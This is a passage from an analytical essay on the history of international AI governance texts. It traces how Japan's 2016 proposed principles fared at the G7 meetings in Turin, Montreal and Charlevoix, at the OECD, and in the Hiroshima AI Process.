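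One can read this as a retreat. In April 2016 Japan had proposed that developers ensure human control and the ability to explain a system's behaviour. Seventeen months later, the G7 only noted that people were discussing some of these subjects. The annex also omits the joint study that Germany, Italy and Japan had welcomed at Takamatsu.

The Turin annex was the first text adopted in the name of all seven governments that did more than mention AI. In it, the United States, Britain, France and Canada accepted that advancing AI was more than a technical matter and that its social effects concerned governments. The record fits an advance better than a retreat, since the ministers had never adopted the principles from which they would have been retreating. They gained broader agreement, but on a text that required very little of anyone.

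### What industry asked for and what the press noticed

Technology companies said little about AI before the meeting. Their associations issued a joint statement. The Japanese version, from Japan's electronics industry association (JEITA), is *2017 G7情報通信大臣会合 イノベーション、デジタル技術、発展を推進するための提言文書* (2017). The statement begins with the free movement of data across borders, then covers privacy, cybersecurity, standards and tax. The Brussels head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which joined the statement, summed it up as a call to "reject data protectionism".

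AI appears in the joint statement only as an example of a new technology. The associations wanted any new rules for such technologies to be based on evidence and widely accepted definitions, and to be limited to concrete harm that consumers or competition were already suffering. A binding version of Japan's principles would have had trouble meeting that standard. An AI system escaping human control was a forecast in 2017, so a rule against it would not have addressed existing harm. The requirement for widely accepted definitions would also have been hard to meet, given the complaints in Japan about how much ordinary software the draft covered.

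The ministers' text contained no rules for AI, so the associations had nothing to object to. This is only weak evidence that the associations influenced the text, because the Japanese version of their statement is dated 22 September, three days before the meeting, and officials usually settle most of a declaration earlier than that.

At the closing press conference, Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, welcomed three results: the free flow of information, open markets and opposition to rules that force companies to store data locally. He did not mention AI. He also said that regulatory frameworks could "either assist or destroy" innovators' ability to improve the world (*Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer at the G7 ICT and Industry Ministerial*).

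Ermert's report from Turin likewise concentrated on data flows and intellectual property. She mentioned AI as a topic for the I-7 and, in her last sentence, as one of the issues that the ministers covered in dedicated documents. She gave more space to the host, Carlo Calenda, Italy's minister of economic development, who feared that digitalisation would "create winners and losers" and provoke a backlash like the one against globalisation. He said he valued the stakeholder conference "because we policy makers know that we don't know". The wording of Annex 2 is similarly tentative, with its understanding, noting and exploring.

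Japan's account of the Turin meeting did not overstate the declaration. MIC's *Results of G7 ICT and Industry Ministerial Meeting* (2017) described Turin as continuing the discussion begun at Takamatsu and reported that the participants would take it further under Canada's presidency. It did not report any agreement on principles for developers.

### The origin of the phrase and the softness of the text

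Japan is the most likely source of "human-centric", though the Italian, Japanese and American governments' accounts of the meeting do not name the delegation that proposed it. The first basic philosophy in Japan's July 2017 draft is "Achieve a human-centered society", in the English wording of Tsuchiya's slides, and the ministers cited that draft in the same annex. Italy may also have contributed, since the Taormina plan was already "people-centered". Both explanations are inferred from similar wording.

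If the phrase did come from Japan, it had lost much of its meaning by the time it appeared in the Turin declaration. The Conference toward AI Network Society had described a human-centred society as one in which everyone enjoys the benefits of AI networks and in which human dignity and individual autonomy are respected. The Turin annex keeps a trace of the first idea in the word "equitably" and omits the second. The Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* later gave the phrase a much larger scope, calling for society to be redesigned "in every way" so that people could use AI effectively and safely.

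The reasons for the text's soft wording are also partly inferred, because the negotiating drafts are not public. The leaders' mandate favoured growth, and Kratsios's remarks suggest that the American delegation would have disliked anything resembling regulation. Both probably mattered, but neither shows that another government removed stronger language proposed by Japan.

Japan may not have proposed any principles at the Turin meeting in September. On 21 and 22 November 2017, the OECD's committee on digital economy policy discussed its future work on AI, including a possible formal recommendation to governments. According to the Japanese council's secretariat, Japan supported the work but told the other members that a recommendation must not be regulatory or binding in a way that discouraged AI development. It also presented the draft guidelines, cautioning that they did not represent the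 Japanese government's unified view. Since Japan still attached this caveat in November, it is unlikely to have pressed the other six governments to adopt the principles two months earlier.

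## What the Charlevoix leaders took from the ministers

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and treated AI largely as a question of jobs and growth. G7 employment and innovation ministers met in Montreal on 27 and 28 March under the theme "Preparing for jobs of the future", and the innovation ministers issued a three-page statement on AI. About ten weeks later, the leaders met at Charlevoix and turned parts of that statement into twelve commitments. They cited the Montreal and Turin meetings, but not Takamatsu.

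### The Montreal statement

The G7 (2018) attached the statement to the chairs' summary of the meeting. In the preamble, the ministers copied the Turin annex's sentence on Takamatsu and Japan's draft guidelines almost word for word, including the mistaken phrase "organized by", so the drafters probably did not consult the Japanese document.

The main text's three themes are growth, trust and inclusivity. Most of the subjects on Japan's list come under trust. The ministers valued trust partly for its economic effects, calling trust and adoption "necessary ingredients for economic growth". They thought safe applications, respect for privacy and "mechanisms to ensure the accountability of AI systems" would encourage both. They also wanted guidance on human intervention in AI decisions, "notably" from industry-led initiatives.

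Two lists of actions follow. In the first, the G7 members "will endeavor to" do six things:

- invest in research, entrepreneurship and workers' readiness for automation;
- encourage research on social and ethical questions, including bias in datasets;
- make the public aware of AI's benefits and wider implications;
- safeguard privacy, invest in cybersecurity and promote industry's research on safety;
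- share good practice on open government data and support voluntary technical standards;
- circulate the statement around the world.

In the second list, the ministers "decided to" further the aims of the statement, facilitate dialogue with the OECD's support, and hold a multistakeholder conference in Canada that autumn. The conference is the easiest promise to check because it was the only one with a date. Canada held it in December 2018, with breakout sessions on "Enabling the Responsible Adoption of AI", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*.

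### The twelve commitments

The G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* is a short text in which the leaders "commit to" twelve numbered items. They fall into six groups:

- **Privacy and security (1, 10 and 11):** safeguard privacy, tell people how AI systems may use their data, and encourage voluntary codes for digital security.
- **Trust and responsibility (2, 5 and 6):** promote research that earns public trust, hold a dialogue with stakeholders, and foster safety and transparency.
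- **Skills and jobs (3 and 8):** support training, and help people whom new kinds of work might leave behind.
- **Inclusion (4 and 9):** involve women and marginalised people in developing AI, and create opportunities for unpaid caregivers.
- **Business use (7):** promote AI in small firms and outside the technology sector.
- **Trade (12):** support open markets and the free flow of information.

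The items are weaker than the word "commit" suggests. The first is a commitment to "endeavour", and most of the others begin with verbs such as promote, support or encourage. The leaders used "ensure" once, in item 11, which requires AI to respect "applicable frameworks" for privacy and data protection that were already in force.

Gender gained the most prominence during Canada's G7 presidency. Six of the leaders' twelve commitments mention women or gender, whereas neither Japan's eight principles nor the Turin annex on AI mentions either. Bias also became more prominent, though Japan's experts had already raised discriminatory training data in their 2017 commentary. The leaders were less specific than the innovation ministers about whom to include. They replaced the Montreal statement's list, which names LGBTQ people, indigenous people and several other groups, with "underrepresented populations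 and marginalized individuals".

Canada and France went further on human rights by themselves. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dated 7 June, they wanted human-centric AI to be "grounded in human rights". The text for all seven countries mentions human rights only in its opening sentence, among the things AI could help safeguard.

### The same ideas in five texts

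The table shows where each idea appears, from Takamatsu to Charlevoix. The first column of texts covers the declaration that the ministers adopted at Takamatsu, and the second covers Japan's handout, which they did not adopt. "General" marks a digital policy provision that does not mention AI.

| Idea | Takamatsu declaration, 2016 | Japan's eight principles, 2016 | Turin, 2017 | Montreal, March 2018 | Charlevoix, June 2018 |
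|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | High standards and "Privacy by Design" (general) | Take care not to infringe it | A "fundamental value" (general); a subject of discussion for AI | Safeguard it and enforce privacy law | Same, and develop "appropriate legal regimes" |
| Security | Support for cybersecurity (general) | Ensure robustness and dependability | Measures for firms (general); a subject of discussion for AI | Invest in cybersecurity | Same, and encourage voluntary codes |
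| Safety | Absent | Take care not to endanger life or body | A subject of discussion | Promote safe and reliable applications | Foster initiatives that promote it |
| Transparency | For rules and standards (general) | Ensure that people can explain and verify behaviour | A foundation of the digital economy (general); a subject of discussion for AI | Explore technologies that protect it | Same, and foster initiatives that promote it |
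| Accountability | Absent | Developers' accountability to stakeholders | A subject of discussion | Mechanisms to ensure it | An issue to address when investing in AI |
| Human control | Absent | Ensure controllability by humans | Absent | Guidance on human intervention | Guidance on human intervention |
| Dignity and autonomy | Absent | Respect both | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| User choice | Choice of online services (general) | Assist users and give them choices | Choice of online services (general) | Absent | Absent |
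| Gender, bias and inclusion | Digital skills for women and other groups (general) | Absent | Women's access to technical studies (general); AI's potential "equitably" realised | Research on bias; involve underrepresented groups | Involve women at all stages; counter bias and stereotypes |
| Unjustified data localisation | Oppose (general) | Absent | Oppose (general) | Oppose | Address as a discriminatory trade practice |
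| Forced source-code disclosure | Oppose, but recognise security checks (general) | Absent | Same as Takamatsu (general) | Same as Takamatsu | Address as a discriminatory trade practice |

Human control has the most uneven history. It was missing at Turin and returned at Montreal in a more limited form, as guidance on when and how people should intervene. Such guidance is of little use if the system cannot be stopped. The leaders also left it unclear who would write the guidance. They promised to "foster initiatives that promote safety and transparency, and provide guidance", so it could come from the governments or from the initiatives. Unlike the ministers, they did not single out industry.

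The leaders at Charlevoix gave accountability less weight than the innovation ministers had in Montreal. The ministers had wanted mechanisms to ensure it, but the leaders listed it with liability, bias and misuse as issues that companies should address while investing in AI that supports economic growth.

Nothing in the G7 texts corresponds to Japan's principle on human dignity and individual autonomy. The Takamatsu and Turin provisions on user choice concern people's freedom to use the websites and services they want, not how an AI system treats them.

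### Source code and data localisation

The two trade clauses at the bottom of the table have a clearer history than most of the AI principles. At Takamatsu, the G7 ministers opposed data localisation requirements that were "unjustifiable taking into account legitimate public policy objectives". They also opposed general policies that require companies to hand over the source code of mass-market software before they can sell in a country, but recognised that governments have a legitimate interest in checking the security of such products.

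These clauses would matter to a company that sells translation software abroad, because a foreign government might require it to keep users' data on local servers or to deposit its code with a ministry before the first sale. In 2016 all the G7 members were already formally opposed to both demands, except where local data storage served a legitimate public purpose. The G7 ministers at Turin repeated the clauses almost word for word, as did the innovation ministers at Montreal.

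Over these two years, the clauses also moved into AI policy. At Takamatsu they appeared in paragraphs on information flows and intellectual property, and at Turin among general principles for the digital economy. The Montreal ministers put them in the economic growth section of their statement on AI, and the leaders put them in the last of their twelve commitments on AI. The leaders also added a mention of forced technology transfer and dropped the sentence about security checks.

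One likely reason for this continuity is that the clauses required little of the G7's own companies. They targeted demands that governments make of foreign firms, while explainability and human control would have placed duties on developers at home. Japan, the host at Takamatsu, also had an interest in the clauses. In a list of national policies attached to the Montreal summary, it reported working with "like-minded countries" against data localisation and compulsory access to source code. One of Japan's positions therefore did carry through to the leaders' text, though not the one its officials usually mention.

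The clauses on source code can conflict with transparency. An official who suspects that lending software discriminates may want to read its code, but the Takamatsu wording allowed for security checks and not for tests of fairness. The conflict is limited, because that wording concerned conditions for entering a market and did not rule out investigating a particular product. Japan's 2017 draft did not require developers to disclose source code.

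### Copied sentences and shared phrases

The Charlevoix leaders cited the Montreal statement, and their first commitment reproduces about 80 words of it with few changes. The main change concerns a clause on developing legal regimes for privacy. Two sets of drafters would hardly have written such a long passage independently. The passage and the citation are therefore better evidence of influence than a shared phrase, which both texts may have taken from a third text or from ordinary usage.

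No such passage connects Japan's eight principles to Charlevoix. "Transparency", "safety" and "accountability" were common words in discussions of AI by 2016. At an OECD forum that November, Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft presented a list from her company's chief executive that included transparency, privacy, accountability and human dignity. Microsoft's list overlaps with Japan's at least as much as the Charlevoix commitments do, but this overlap is no reason to think either list came from the other.

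The same forum influenced the Turin annex much more clearly. In the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), dated 10 February, officials reported confidence that AI would help with worldwide problems "related to the environment, transportation or health", because scientists could use it to spot "complex cause and effect relationships". Seven months later, the G7 ministers used both phrases in Annex 2, in the same order. The second phrase can be traced further back to Lynette Webb, a policy manager at Google, who had told the forum that AI could help scientists understand "hugely complex cause and effect relationships". The path from her remark to a G7 text is easier to trace than that of any one of Japan's principles.

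The Turin drafters probably also took "human-centric" from the OECD summary, since they borrowed from it elsewhere. The summary has a heading about "human-centric AI, that respects the rules of societies", which is close to the Turin ministers' approach "in harmony with our laws, our policies and our values". It is also five months older than Japan's July 2017 draft, whose "human-centered society" seemed the most likely source when compared with the Turin declaration alone. Japan may still have contributed indirectly, because Yuko Harayama of its Cabinet Office had described plans for a human-centred "Society 5.0" to the forum.

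### The route through the OECD

Japan had more visible influence at the OECD than at the G7. The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy holds a forum on a new technology every two years. Its members chose AI for November 2016 "with strong support" from MIC, according to the OECD's event page. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, thanked the ministry for encouraging the OECD to take up AI.

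Susumu Hirano, who led the work on principles for MIC's expert group, presented the eight principles there and applied them to a driverless car that must choose between protecting its occupants and minimising casualties. According to the summary, he also said that the participating countries at Takamatsu had accepted Takaichi's proposal to convene stakeholders and "formulate principles for AI development". This early version of the claim that the G7 had agreed at Takamatsu goes further than Tsuchiya's later slide, which described the countries as agreeing only to take the lead in discussions. When OECD staff described Takamatsu on the event page, they mentioned support for research and attention to AI's wider effects, but no agreement on principles.

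Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy policy division, closed the forum by saying that the OECD planned to do analytical work in 2017 and might then draft guidance or a formal recommendation in 2018. It would build on work in Japan, the United States and Britain, and on private initiatives.

The ministry and the OECD next organised a joint conference in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017, according to MIC's *Holding International Conferences on AI* (2017). It took place a month after Turin, so it cannot have shaped the declaration. Wyckoff (2023) recalled in *Approaches to AI Regulation and Global Governance* that the experts there agreed that AI called for national and international policy frameworks.

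In its background report for the Montreal meeting, the OECD (2018) listed "developing a common approach to artificial intelligence" among four shared challenges for the G7. It credited the Takamatsu ministers with agreeing on research, adoption and the need to consider AI's wider implications, and again did not mention principles.

An OECD expert group began scoping AI principles in 2018 and finished in February 2019, and the OECD adopted them in May. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that the rapid development of AI calls for a "stable policy environment" that would encourage "a human-centric approach to trustworthy AI". The Charlevoix leaders had also wanted a "stable policy environment" that "promotes innovation". The shared wording suggests that the OECD borrowed from Charlevoix, but the phrase is too common to prove it.

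### From Takamatsu to the Hiroshima AI Process

Japanese officials have since linked Takamatsu to Japan's next G7 presidency, in 2023. Teramura and Iida (2025), in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, start their timeline of AI governance with Japan's proposal of April 2016 and continue it through the OECD's 2019 recommendation to the Hiroshima AI Process and the reporting framework of 2025. Another MIC official, Nishigata, says in *Greetings from Hosting Government* that Japan "initiated the G7 discussion on AI" in 2016. MIC's vice-minister, Tominaga, had made a more modest claim in December 2017, saying that Japan had "suggested" that the G7 lead discussions toward guidelines, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial intelligence holds enticing promise, needs framework, say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018).

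Some people outside the Japanese government support the line, at least as far as 2019. Wyckoff titled one of his slides "How it began: 2016 G7 in Takamatsu". He is a good witness because he opened the OECD forum himself, though he led a directorate that MIC had supported. His slides also keep the original title of Japan's handout, "Proposal of Discussion". The OECD instead dates its work on AI from the 2016 forum in the background note to its recommendation (OECD, 2024). The two accounts are compatible, since MIC had pressed for the forum's theme. Ken Sakamura of Toyo University wrote in *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit* (2023) that discussions began after Japan's proposal, "leading to" the OECD's principles.

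The boldest version of this claim comes from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group. Its *G7 and Artificial Intelligence* states that the standards proposed by Shinzo Abe, Japan's prime minister in 2016, "became the OECD AI Principles". The same page also makes the weaker claim that Japan's eight principles are "very similar" to the OECD's. CAIDP is independent of the ministry, but it joined the partners' group of the Hiroshima process in October 2025.

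The OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI, as Wyckoff summarised them, share transparency, security, safety and accountability with Japan's list, but controllability and user assistance are not among the headings. This overlap doesn't settle how much the OECD took from Japan. Hirano told the forum that Japan had modelled its list on the OECD's own privacy guidelines, so some of the similarity may come from that older text. There is much stronger evidence that Japan took part in the process. MIC promoted the subject, sent speakers and co-hosted a conference, and Nishigata worked at the OECD from 2017 to 2021, where he helped to develop the principles. Japan helped to start the OECD's work and contributed to it, but CAIDP's "became" leaves out the other contributors.

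The last link, from 2019 to Hiroshima, is the least direct. Teramura and Iida's own account of the origins of the Hiroshima process begins with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The agenda that the G7 leaders suggested for the process in May 2023 included copyright and disinformation, neither of which had been on Japan's 2016 list.

In form, however, the outcome is close to what Japan had proposed at Takamatsu in 2016, which was voluntary guidance for developers. Turin, Montreal and Charlevoix had mostly been about what governments would do or discuss. In 2023 the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, with eleven actions on matters such as risk assessment, security and labelling AI-made content. These actions resemble Japan's proposal much less than the voluntary method does. In Teramura and Iida's outline, none of the eleven is specifically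 about human control.

The reporting framework provides a modest check on how organisations apply the code. They answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework opened in February 2025, and by July the participants included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, a South Korean preparatory school and Preferred Networks, which had criticised MIC's definition of AI. Twenty-five organisations had published reports by 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The OECD launched a second version in June and has since begun to analyse the new reports (OECD, 2026). Its *Governing agentic AI* examines what they disclose about AI agents.
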